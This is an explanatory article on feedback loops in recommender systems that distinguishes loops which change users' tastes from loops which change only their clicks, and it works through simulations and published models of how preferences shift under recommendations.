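# How recommender systems change tastes and outcomes: feedback loops and their long-run effects

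## Recommender systems and how they learn from their users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (posts, films, songs, products) to show each user, based on predictions learned from past behaviour. They order social media feeds, pick the next video and select products to display in online shops. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommender systems now account for the overwhelming majority of the content that people consume on platforms.

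A recommender system learns from behaviour that it partly causes. People mostly click on what appears on the screen, and the system chooses what appears there, so its predictions shape the data later used to improve them. Researchers call this a feedback loop, and it can work in two ways. Recommendations may change people's tastes, meaning what they like, are interested in or believe, or they may change only what people click, watch or buy. Consumption changes in both cases, so the two are easy to confuse, but they distort the data differently and call for different remedies.

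### One recommendation, step by step

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes automated decisions with a small set of symbols and illustrates them with a platform that recommends a single video. A slightly fuller version of the example has a user called Ana and a supply of baking videos.

Ana's taste for baking videos is θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes. The platform has only a set of recorded features, x. In the simplest case, x is the share of past baking recommendations that she clicked, so if she clicked six out of ten, x = 0.6. A learned function f uses x to predict how likely she is to click the next one, ŷ = f(x). Suppose the prediction is 0.55. A decision rule shows the video (d = 1) if ŷ is above 0.5 and leaves it out (d = 0) otherwise, so Ana sees the video. She clicks, and the platform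 records the outcome, y = 1. The platform adds the pair (0.6, 1) to a store of such pairs from all users, then retrains f by refitting it on the enlarged store before the next round.

Ana's own record has changed too. She has now clicked on seven of eleven, so x has risen to 0.64. The same click was the outcome of one recommendation and became a feature for the next, which is one reason effects on outcomes and effects on features are hard to separate in practice.

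Real systems usually rank items by predicted score and show the top of the list, rather than using a fixed threshold as this sketch does. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the classic way of computing the score, matrix factorisation. It gives each user u a list of numbers p_u and each item i a list q_i, typically 20 to 100 numbers long, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results: s(u, i) = p_u · q_i. Nobody decides in advance what the entries mean. The fitting procedure adjusts them to reproduce past behaviour, and one entry may end up corresponding to something like comedy versus drama. Since every user's score for an item depends on the same q_i, one person's click can change q_i and therefore what other people see. Newer systems compute the lists with neural networks but still combine them in the same way.

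The social network X has published parts of its code, so outsiders can study a recommender system of realistic size. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the main feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, discards those that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen, and attaches features to the rest. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each post, including the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The base score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, which further multipliers adjust. Under the default settings, for example, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The published code sets every weight in the sum to zero because X loads the real values from elsewhere, so outsiders can see which behaviours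 the system predicts but not how much each one counts towards the score.

X has since rebuilt its ranking around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In its May 2026 release notes, X (2026) says that the model's main input is the user's engagement history and that the company has removed every hand-designed feature. The recorded features x are then little more than a list of past actions, many of which were responses to earlier recommendations.

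### Clicks, answers and silence

The outcomes in these examples are all implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a platform records as people use it, such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Explicit feedback is what people report when asked, through star ratings, thumbs or surveys. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe implicit signals as plentiful but noisy and biased, and explicit signals as more direct but scarcer, with their own biases in who responds.

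Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a satisfaction question to about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. Kuaishou therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. In contrast, nearly every view produces data on clicks and watch time, and Kuaishou's ranking model updates on that data continuously.

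Platforms therefore rely on behaviour, which is an imperfect measure of taste. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, points out that a click depends on whether the system showed the item, how high it placed it, how often the item had appeared before and how earlier recommendations had shaped the user's habits. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests and compared the answers with the rules of thumb it had been using to infer interest. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they marked as matches were matches according to viewers. A model trained on survey answers reached 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it marked as matches were still wrong. That model also takes the main system's predictions of engagement as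 inputs, so even a survey-based score is not independent of behaviour.

Bakhshi and colleagues, who also work at Meta, collected 63,708 answers to a question about whether people would come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They then calculated the mutual information between each engagement signal and the answers, which measures how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was below 0.15 for every signal. The low values may partly reflect how rare some actions are, since an action as rare as a share can carry only a little information about anything. Data from Kuaishou seem to show a closer link between behaviour and satisfaction, as viewers who called a video unsatisfying had also engaged with it less than they usually do. The two findings can both be true if behaviour tracks the answers on average but predicts any single answer poorly.

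A deeper gap is that the data leave out items the system never showed. Ben has clicked on three of ten baking videos, so x = 0.3, and suppose f(0.3) = 0.2. The rule sets d = 0, so Ben sees no baking video, produces no outcome, and his x stays at 0.3. If he takes up baking next month, this pipeline cannot register it unless other people's clicks happen to shift f. De Pasquale and colleagues call the general problem exposure bias, meaning that a missing click may show either that someone was not interested or that the item was never on the screen. Searches and items shown at random to gather data give a platform some information about things it did not recommend, but surveys mostly do not. Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. Meta's question about returning is better because it can also appear after a skipped video, but the system still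 chose that video.

The items shown beside a recommendation also matter. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure from competition, where some items tend to appear beside popular alternatives and others beside unpopular ones. By its strict standard, a model resists exposure bias only if its rankings end up the same, as data accumulate, whatever the pattern of past exposure. A model that meets this standard can still rank items incorrectly because of other biases.

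### The two links of a loop

A feedback loop exists when a system's output affects its later inputs. In a recommender, this requires two causal links. Recommendations must affect the user, as when showing Ana a video changes what she likes or does, and the user's behavior must affect later recommendations. A roadside billboard lacks the second link because it may influence drivers but stays the same whatever they do. A system that adapted to Ana without affecting her would lack the first link.

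Studies often test only one link in the feedback loop. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) sort the research by dividing the loop into three variables: what the system shows (exposure), what the user thinks and what the user engages with. Researchers who program bots to watch partisan videos, and find that the bots are then shown more of them, have tested the step from engagement to exposure. Experiments on political advertising test the step from exposure to what the user thinks. Stray and colleagues judge that every step probably exists in some form, often with small effects that depend on the setting, but the studies measure their variables so differently that the results can't simply be chained together. They also observe that the algorithm determines only the step from engagement to exposure, while human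 psychology and the rest of society govern the others.

In their view, a feedback loop matters only if it changes what people think. That requirement makes sense in a debate about radicalisation, but it is too narrow for the question of what a recommender learns, because clicks that no longer match users' tastes still affect what it recommends.

Technical research often omits the loop. The usual test of a new method replays a fixed log of past behaviour and checks how well the method predicts it. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) explains that this test cannot reveal a loop because the way users would have responded to the new recommendations never feeds back into the system. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline tests of this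 kind, without updating the model. Their own search started with 347 papers and ended with 24 that had tested a bias correction in repeated simulated rounds or on live users.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop dampens it. Engineers call these "positive" and "negative" loops, which causes confusion because other writers use those words for loops with good or bad results.

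A small calculation shows what the two links contribute. Suppose the platform permanently adds ten percentage points to the share of baking videos in Ana's feed. Let a be the number of points by which baking's share of her clicks rises for each extra point of exposure, and b the number of points of exposure that the system adds for each extra point of clicks. If Dₙ is the total extra exposure after n rounds, then

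Dₙ₊₁ = 10 + ab·Dₙ, starting from D₀ = 10.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the extra exposure goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and settles at 10/(1 − ab) = 20 points. The loop is reinforcing, but it levels off at double the original push. Exposure keeps climbing only if ab is 1 or more, and then only until the feed is all baking. If either link is zero, there is no loop, however strong the other link is, so a study of a single link cannot establish that a loop exists.

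If Ana instead tires of baking as she sees more of it, with a = −0.5, the extra exposure falls to 5, rises to 7.5 and settles at about 6.7, below the original 10. This is a balancing loop. Balancing loops can still be unstable. With ab = −1.5, the swings would widen every round until they hit the limits of the feed.

Real loops are not this linear, and a and b shrink as the feed fills up. Stray and colleagues give several reasons to expect saturation: a recommender may include a step that enforces variety, people have limited time, and friends, family and other media influence them too. X's code enforces variety by lowering the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed. De Pasquale and colleagues attribute the amplification of bias to positive loops, but Pagan and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether the whole system settles down, and in what state,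 which can be quite undesirable.

### Where a decision can feed back

So far "the user" has covered several things that a recommendation might change. Pagan and colleagues separate five places in the pipeline where a decision can feed back:

- It can change who uses the system, as when people who get poor recommendations leave and stop supplying data.
- It can change the person, so that θ itself moves, as when a diet of news articles shifts someone's political opinion.
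- It can change the recorded features x, since a viewing history fills up with whatever the system served, whether or not the viewer's interests moved.
- It can change the training data, because a pair (x, y) enters the store only if the system showed the item.
- It can change the outcome y before anyone records it, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest and thereby makes default likelier; this becomes a loop once the altered outcome goes back into training or evaluation.

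Several of these loops can operate at once. The discussion below focuses on the loop through the person, called the preference loop, and the loop through the outcome, called the outcome loop. The outcome loop has received much less attention under any name. Pagan and colleagues placed only one of the 24 papers they reviewed on feedback and fairness in that category.

A change in a user's tastes can look identical in a platform's records to a change in what the user is shown. Suppose baking videos move to the top of Ana's feed and her clicks on them rise from ten a week to fifteen. She may have come to enjoy baking more, or she may have clicked more because those videos were the first thing on her screen, with no change in her interest. The log is the same in both cases, so retraining on it produces the same model, and she gets the same feed the next week.

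## The difference between changing tastes and changing outcomes

A recommendation can change a person's taste, θ, or the process that turns that taste into an outcome, y, such as a click. Pagan and colleagues write this process as a function t, so that y = t(θ). The process is noisy, but people with a strong interest in baking generally click on baking videos more often than people with a weak one.

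In a preference loop, the recommendation changes θ but not the function t. Ana clicks more because she likes baking more than she used to. In an outcome loop, θ stays the same, but t also depends on the recommendation d, so y = t(θ, d). Ana clicks more because the video is at the top of her screen. Either effect becomes a loop only when it reaches the data used to train or evaluate the system.

Pagan and colleagues give an example of an outcome loop from medicine. A model predicts that a critically ill patient will probably die, so doctors give painkillers instead of a treatment that might have worked. The patient dies, and the hospital's data now contain one more correct prediction. Nothing in the record shows that the patient may have had a fair chance of survival when the model made its prediction.

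The preference loop is harder to call an error. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes that recommender systems shape preferences and then treat the results as "ground truth". This is accurate in one sense, because the person now has these preferences, but it would be a mistake to think the person formed them independently of the system.

### One simulation, run with each loop

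Pagan and colleagues built a small simulation that shows how the two loops differ. It has one video and 1,000 users in two groups. Average interest in the video is 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both. The platform predicts, recommends and retrains as in Ana's first example. It puts the video among the top recommendations only if the prediction is above 0.5. It predicts with an S-shaped curve fitted by logistic regression, and the model has no data on which group a user belongs to.

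In the preference version, a user's new taste is a weighted average of the old taste and the latest recommendation, which counts as 1 if the system showed the video and 0 if not. Users who start above 0.5 tend to get the video, so their interest rises and they keep getting it, while users who start below 0.5 lose interest. The simulation settles with average interest very high in one group and very low in the other. Pagan and colleagues classify the widened gap as historical bias, because the data describe the two groups correctly but earlier decisions helped make them so different.

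This polarisation depends heavily on the assumption, which Pagan and colleagues state in a footnote, that interest falls whenever the system leaves the video out. That may be reasonable for a series that people forget once it disappears from their feed, but it is much less plausible for a hobby or a political conviction, which people also encounter elsewhere. If leaving the video out has no effect on taste, a user who starts at 0.7 still climbs towards 1, but a user who starts at 0.3 stays at 0.3. The gap still grows, from 0.4 to nearly 0.7, but nobody's interest falls towards zero. If people tire of what they see too often, the gap could even shrink. The simulation shows what follows from a rule about how tastes change, but it can't be used to test whether the rule is true.

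The outcome version starts with the same users but keeps their tastes fixed. A recommendation raises the probability of a click by 0.2, and the lack of one lowers it by 0.2, though a user can presumably still find the video further down the page. The model begins with no bias. As it retrains, its prediction curve gets steeper, because people who receive the recommendation click more than their interest alone would predict and everyone else clicks less. After about 10,000 time-steps, the gap between predicted and true interest, ŷ − θ, settles near +0.2 for the high-interest group and −0.2 for the low-interest group. Pagan and colleagues call this measurement bias, because the recorded clicks now reflect taste less accurately.

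The error is the same size as the effect that the simulation assumes, and it would be hard to notice. The model has learned the altered click rates accurately, so a platform that checked the model's predictions against new clicks would find that they matched closely.

An outcome loop can also determine who gets the video. Suppose a third user, Carla, has a taste of 0.4, and the platform predicts her next click from her past click rate. If the system happens to start by showing her the video, she clicks 60% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the system keeps showing it. If it starts by leaving the video out, she clicks 20% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the system keeps leaving it out. For anyone with a taste between 0.3 and 0.7, either initial choice produces a click rate that seems to justify it. Pagan and colleagues mention an unlucky case in which people keep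 receiving recommendations because they clicked on similar things before, despite having no interest in them.

### Two users, the same clicks

The two loops can closely resemble each other. For example, if Ana's taste for baking videos is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3, the system shows a baking video to Ana (d = 1) and not to Ben (d = 0). Under the outcome loop, with the same effect of 0.2, their click rates become 0.9 and 0.1 in the first round and stay there.

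For the preference loop, let each recommendation move taste by a small amount:

θ′ = 0.95θ + 0.05d

The weights are only illustrative. After n rounds, Ana's taste is 1 − 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ and Ben's is 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ. Their click rates equal their tastes.

| | Outcome loop: Ana / Ben | Preference loop: Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 |
| After 1 round | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.715 / 0.285 |
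| After 10 rounds | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.18 |
| After 21 rounds | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.898 / 0.102 |
| System switched off after round 21 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.898 / 0.102 |

Someone who looked at the click rates only at round 21 could not tell the preference loop from the outcome loop. A model fitted to those rates would predict about 0.9 for Ana in both cases. That prediction matches her taste under the preference loop but is 0.2 too high under the outcome loop.

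Switching the system off shows whether the loop changed users' tastes or only their outcomes. Here, "off" means that both users find the video in a neutral place, which neither encourages nor discourages clicks, and that their tastes stop moving. Setting d = 0 for everyone would not work, because leaving the video out is itself a downward push under both sets of rules. With the system off, Ana and Ben return to 0.7 and 0.3 if the loop changed only their outcomes, but stay where they are if it changed their tastes.

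The match at round 21 is also temporary. If the system keeps running, the preference loop moves Ana and Ben to about 0.99 and 0.01 by round 60, while the outcome loop leaves them at 0.9 and 0.1. Using speed to tell the two loops apart would be risky, though, because one good film can change a taste in an evening, and an effect on clicks may take weeks to build up, for instance if users are slow to trust the top slot.

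### Different errors need different remedies

| | Preference loop | Outcome loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the data misstate | Where tastes came from: the record is right about what people like now, but the system helped to produce it | The tastes themselves: clicks overstate interest in what the system promotes and understate interest in what it leaves out |
| What happens to consumption | It changes because people want different things | It changes because the same people face a different screen |
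| What persists when recommendations stop | The new taste, until something else changes it | Nothing, unless the effect is stored somewhere other than in tastes |
| Which remedy fits | Decide which changes of taste are acceptable and limit the others | Correct the outcomes for how the system presented the items, or measure taste in another way |

The word "bias" means different things in the two columns. Measurement bias is a statistical gap between a record and the thing it represents. Historical bias, as Pagan and colleagues define it, involves an injustice in which past treatment has left one group worse off than another. That definition makes sense for loans and college places. But if one group likes baking videos more than another does, that may not be unjust, even if a recommender caused the whole difference. Finding a preference loop therefore doesn't establish whether anything has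 gone wrong.

A correction that works for one loop can introduce an error in the other. Suppose the platform knows that its recommendations raise click rates by 0.2, so it subtracts 0.2 from Ana's click rate of 0.9. Under the outcome loop, where recommendations change her clicks but not her taste, this recovers her true taste of 0.7. Under the preference loop, recommendations have changed her taste itself to about 0.9, so the correction introduces an error of 0.2.

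*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) offers the best-developed remedy for the preference loop. They point out that the usual measures of engagement put no value on preference change, so a system could overwrite someone's preferences entirely and still score well if the person stayed engaged. In their proposal, a model trained on past behaviour first estimates how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. The designer then chooses a "safe" path for those tastes as a yardstick. Finally, the designer penalises the recommender according to how much better its chosen items suit the tastes it would produce than the tastes on the safe path. If the safe path for Ana is to stay at 0.7, a system that takes her to 0.9 and goes on showing her baking videos receives a penalty of about 0.2 each time.

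Under the outcome loop Ana's taste never changes, so the penalty should be zero and would not correct the distorted clicks. In practice it might not be zero, because Carroll and colleagues infer tastes from choices by assuming a known rule for how people choose from a list given what they like. If that rule ignores the effect of the top slot, Ana's jump from 0.7 to 0.9 looks like a change of taste. A designer therefore needs a fairly good account of how recommendations affect outcomes before trying to control how they affect tastes.

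The choice of a safe path is also contentious. Carroll and colleagues call staying at the initial taste a very crude option, since people change their minds all the time. They also suggest the path that tastes would take under a recommender that picked items at random, to approximate having no recommender. They accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that the method misses what matters, because some people welcome the way a recommender changes them. Someone who joins a music service hoping to get into jazz wants a change that random songs might never produce. On this view, the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to find out people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what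 to prefer. This seems right as a criticism of judging changes against a safe path, although platforms can't observe meta-preferences any more than they can observe that path.

### Effects that outlast a recommendation without changing tastes

In the example of Ana and Ben, only taste can make an effect last after the system is turned off. On real platforms, effects can also last through stored state, which is anything besides taste that remains after a recommendation. Stored state can make an outcome loop look like a preference loop.

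Followed accounts are the clearest case. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. A follow lasts until the user removes it. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds that the switchers would have seen than in the feeds of those who did not switch. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a small subsample who ran a browser extension.

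Turning off an algorithm doesn't give users the feed they would have had if they had never used it. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed. If their clicks also stayed the same, an observer might conclude that the algorithm had permanently changed their tastes, even though the accounts they still followed would be part of the explanation. Their tastes may also have changed, since switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions in the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways that no survey captured.

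An effect can also persist in the system's own profile of a user. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, the treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

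Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system detecting an existing demand. In their account, it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it received few signals of their interest, and these were too weak to change its policy. The campaign made celebrity videos more likely to appear in the feed, users responded, and the system kept recommending similar videos. This could happen without any change in taste. The researchers cite changes in what the feed contained afterwards and differences between users who had previously seen a lot of such content and users who had not. A new liking for celebrities could produce some of the same results, but their explanation fits the evidence well and shows that a lasting effect need not involve a lasting change of taste.

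A feedback loop that updates users' profiles can correct a platform's errors as well as cause them. In another run of Pagan and colleagues' simulation, the platform begins by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2. The users' new clicks are added to their profiles, and because those clicks accurately reflect their tastes, the error is gone after 50,000 time-steps.

Information is a harder case, because what lasts is in the user's head. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, ran an experiment on a film-recommendation site to separate two ways a recommendation might work. It might bring a film to someone's attention, or give them information about how much they would enjoy it. The second effect was stronger. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that the researchers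 separated the two effects by asking people what they believed about films they had not yet seen.

A person's belief about whether they would enjoy a film is better understood as a forecast of their taste than as part of it. The forecast can change while the taste stays the same, and it lasts from one day to the next, so it belongs with stored state. Political beliefs, by contrast, count as part of θ because they are what researchers want to know about. An accurate recommendation makes people's choices a better measure of their taste, because they choose more films they actually like, while a misleading one makes those choices a worse measure, at least until they have watched the film.

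### Habit and the lasting effect of past choices

Economists studied a version of this problem long before recommender systems. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two possible explanations. Unemployment may itself make future unemployment more likely, which he calls true state dependence. Or some people may have been more prone to unemployment all along, so past unemployment predicts future unemployment without causing it. He calls this spurious state dependence.

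Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. In a feed, drawing a red ball corresponds to clicking on a baking video. If people have urns with different mixtures that never change, a past click helps predict the next one only because it is evidence of which mixture the person has. If everyone starts with the same mixture and each red ball drawn adds more red balls, clicking on a baking video makes later clicks on baking videos more likely. Heckman also describes urns whose contents change at random, whatever the owner draws. These fairly represent people whose interests drift for reasons unrelated to the platform.

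Fixed differences between users can make past clicks seem to have a large effect on later ones. Suppose half of all users have a fixed taste of 0.7 and the other half have a fixed taste of 0.3. Among people who clicked last time, 70% are from the keener half, so the chance that one of them clicks again is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Among people who did not click, it is 42%. A careless analyst would attribute this 16-point gap to the experience of watching. Heckman found the same problem in data on married women's employment, where methods that did not properly account for fixed differences greatly overstated the influence of past work on present work. Among women past their childbearing years, he still found a real influence after allowing for differences of a very general kind.

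True state dependence covers more than preference loops. Heckman's definition includes any case where experience alters "preferences, prices, or constraints". If Ana's click leads the system to fill her screen with baking videos, or leads her to follow a baking channel, the click affects her later behaviour even if she likes baking no more than before. Evidence of true state dependence therefore rules out the explanation that users merely differed from the start, but it doesn't rule out an outcome loop.

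Habits fall somewhere between changed tastes and changed outcomes. In one of Heckman's urn models, each red ball drawn adds more red balls, but the first black ball removes everything the current run has added. Many people probably have viewing habits like this. Someone watches baking videos every night after dinner, misses a week on holiday and never starts again. While the habit lasts, it survives a change of algorithm, as a taste would. But the person's clicks overstate how much they enjoy the videos, as in an outcome loop. It seems best to treat such a habit as stored state if a break in routine is enough to end it, and as a taste if the person would miss the videos and look for them, though many cases won't fit neatly into either category.

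### If preference is whatever people choose

A more radical objection is that there is no θ behind the clicks. In one tradition in economics, a preference is just a summary of what someone chooses, and talk of what they "really" like adds nothing. On this view, if Ana clicks on 90% of the baking videos she is shown, her preference is 0.9, and the outcome loop seems to disappear by definition.

Choices reveal preferences only relative to the options on offer. Moving a baking video from the top of a screen to halfway down changes those options, if only because the video takes more effort to reach. We can therefore tell changed preferences from changed outcomes by comparing choices, without appealing to a user's inner life. Suppose a user sees the same screen before and after a month of recommendations. She will choose differently the second time if her preferences have changed, but not if only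 her outcomes have.

The objection does undermine the claim that Ana's clicks overstate her taste by 0.2. That claim requires some arrangement of the screen in which clicks reflect her true taste. The simulation can provide one because the programmer sets θ first and then adds the push. On a real platform, every video appears somewhere or not at all, and each position has some effect on clicks. A random order, a chronological feed and a survey could each serve as a baseline, but their results can differ for the same person, so any estimate of measurement bias is relative to the baseline chosen.

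When we hold the screen fixed, changes to the accounts a person follows or to the system's profile of them don't count as changes in preference, because they affect only what appears on the screen. New information and habits do count, because someone who has learned that a film is good, or who now picks baking videos without thinking, will choose differently from an identical screen.

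## Mathematical models in which tastes change

The preference loop moved Ana's taste from 0.7 towards 1, and nothing pulled it back. Each recommendation closed a twentieth of the remaining distance, so her starting point gradually stopped mattering. Mathematical models differ mainly in what they include to counteract this movement, and that choice largely determines whether tastes in the model end up extreme.

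### An opinion with an anchor

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, give the user a lasting attachment to her starting point. She reads news about one political issue, and her opinion θ lies between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour). Every article is either against (r = −1) or in favour (r = +1). After each one, her opinion becomes

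θₜ₊₁ = αθ₀ + βθₜ + γrₜ

where θ₀ is her initial opinion and the three weights add up to 1. So α is the strength of the anchor, β the weight of her current opinion and γ the influence of the article. The headline alone has this influence, whether or not she clicks.

A reader with opinion θ clicks on an article with probability (1 + θr)/2, where r is 1 or −1 depending on the article's side. A reader at θ = 0.6 therefore clicks on 80% of the articles that agree with her and 20% of the others. The recommender tracks the click rate for each side. It shows the side with the higher rate 95% of the time and the other side a share ε = 5% of the time.

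Suppose Dana starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15, values that Rossi and colleagues use in several simulations. If the system settles on favourable articles, her average opinion in the long run is

[αθ₀ + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ) = (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.30 = 0.6.

If a few early clicks happen to favour the other side, the plus sign becomes a minus and Dana ends at −0.3. By then she clicks on 65% of the opposing articles and 35% of the favourable ones, so the click record supports the system's choice. Carla's clicks also supported whichever choice the system made first, but her taste stayed the same, while Dana's has changed.

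Both endings are possible for anyone whose initial opinion is within (γ/α)(1 − 2ε) of neutral. With Dana's weights, that range is −0.9 to 0.9. If the anchor weighs twice as much as the article, the range shrinks to −0.45 to 0.45. As long as the ratio of γ to α stays the same, the weight β affects only how fast the opinion reaches either ending.

Showing Dana articles at random would move her to 0.15, closer to neutral than where she began, because the articles average zero. Random recommendations therefore change tastes in this model, which counts against Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that such recommendations could stand in for having no recommender.

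Users with more extreme opinions also click more. Dana clicks on 77% of what she sees if her opinion ends at 0.6, compared with 50% under random recommendations. More randomness reduces both the clicks and the effect on opinion, but not in proportion. For a user who starts neutral, halving the effect on her opinion removes three quarters of the extra clicks. This recommender only compares past click rates, but a system trained over long horizons could get more clicks by shifting tastes.

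### Separating the user's drift from the system's narrowing

Dana's feed narrows while her opinion moves, which makes it hard to say what each contributes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, begin by taking the recommender's choices out. They suppose that a user sees one item, or one category of items, forever, and ask what happens to her interest in it. Interest here can be any positive or negative number. In the simplest case,

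θₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)θₜ + b.

If k is above 0, interest generally diverges exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k. For a fixed article, Dana's rule has this form with k = β − 1 = −0.3, so interest settles.

Jiang and colleagues call a loop degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. It is weakly degenerate if interest may return between ever larger excursions, and strongly degenerate if interest moves away permanently. Even a taste that rises or falls by one on each toss of a fair coin is weakly degenerate, although nothing in that process is self-reinforcing. When steps are limited in size, their condition for strong degeneracy is an average outward push that does not fade as interest grows, which is closer to what people usually mean by a runaway loop.

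A taste that settles can still settle at an extreme. Under Ana's rule, her taste settles at 1, the end of her scale. Jiang and colleagues can count this as degenerate too, by stretching a bounded scale so that its ends lie at infinity.

The paper then adds the recommender back to the model. According to the paper, it can only speed up or slow down changes driven by the user's own psychology. In the simulation, a user sees five items per round from a pool of 100. Clicking an item raises her interest in it by a fixed step δ, and ignoring it lowers her interest by the same amount. Each item has its own δ, drawn from between −0.01 and 0.01. The paper states that interest in every item diverges, but that can't be right for items with a negative δ, because they create a balancing loop in which liking an item leads to clicks and clicks reduce the liking.

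Every system except a purely random one soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. A system given the user's exact current interests moved those interests away from their starting point faster than two systems that had to learn them by trying items out. Random selection caused the slowest drift but did not prevent it. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed system sped up the drift, because it uncovered items with larger steps that the system had not been recommending. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

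Adding new items can stop the runaway altogether. With a finite pool, the system must show at least one item again and again, but with a growing pool it can limit how often it shows each item. Adding five new items per round, the same number the user saw, stopped the runaway for the random system and the two learning systems. It did not help when the system always chose the items the user currently liked most.

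This remedy assumes that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. If watching one baking video raises interest in the others, adding new baking videos would not be enough. The supply of topics would have to keep growing, which seems impossible for any real catalogue.

### A taste that stays ahead of the prediction

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption by modelling matrix factorisation, which scores each item by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list for the item. The system uses an S-shaped curve to turn the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, and it is more likely to show items with higher scores. After each reaction, it adjusts the user's list to reduce its prediction error. Similar items have similar lists, so liking one baking video raises the scores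 of the others.

The user's true probability of liking an item is the predicted probability plus a drift, which is positive for items with positive scores and negative for items with negative scores. At a score of 0.7, for example, the system predicts 67%, but a moderately sensitive user likes the item 83% of the time. The system raises the score to catch up, but the drift then applies to the new score, so the true probability moves whenever the prediction does. In the outcome loop simulated by Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, the prediction caught up with the inflated clicks and stopped.

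Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, a user's preferences stay the same only if the user has none, and that this state is unstable. If a user starts with any preference, their preferences grow stronger overall every round. In the simulations, the probability that a user likes each item moved towards 0 or 1.

The proof doesn't show how fast this happens, and the drift becomes tiny for strong tastes. At a score of 3, the system predicts 95% and the drift adds about 0.002 percentage points. The growth therefore becomes very slow, but it never reverses. A more important limitation is that the user has no starting taste of her own to return to, because the model defines her taste as the system's estimate plus a push.

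The same paper reports an experiment on Facebook users whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline but permitted nudity over a week. The researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

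Kalimeris and colleagues take this as support for breaking such loops, but the experiment did not measure tastes. If the loop had made people like these videos more, one might expect engagement to fall when the videos became rarer, at least at first. Engagement rose, which fits at least as well with an outcome loop, in which people had been clicking on videos they didn't much want.

### Moving towards what one likes and away from the rest

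Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model the direction of a taste and leave its strength fixed. They represent the taste θ and each item q as arrows of length 1. The user's liking for an item is θ · q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she sees item q, her taste becomes

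θₜ₊₁ ∝ θₜ + η(θₜ · q)q

where η sets the size of the step and ∝ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. If she likes the item, her taste turns towards it, and if she dislikes the item, her taste turns away. Psychologists call the underlying tendency biased assimilation: people find support for what they already think, even in mixed evidence.

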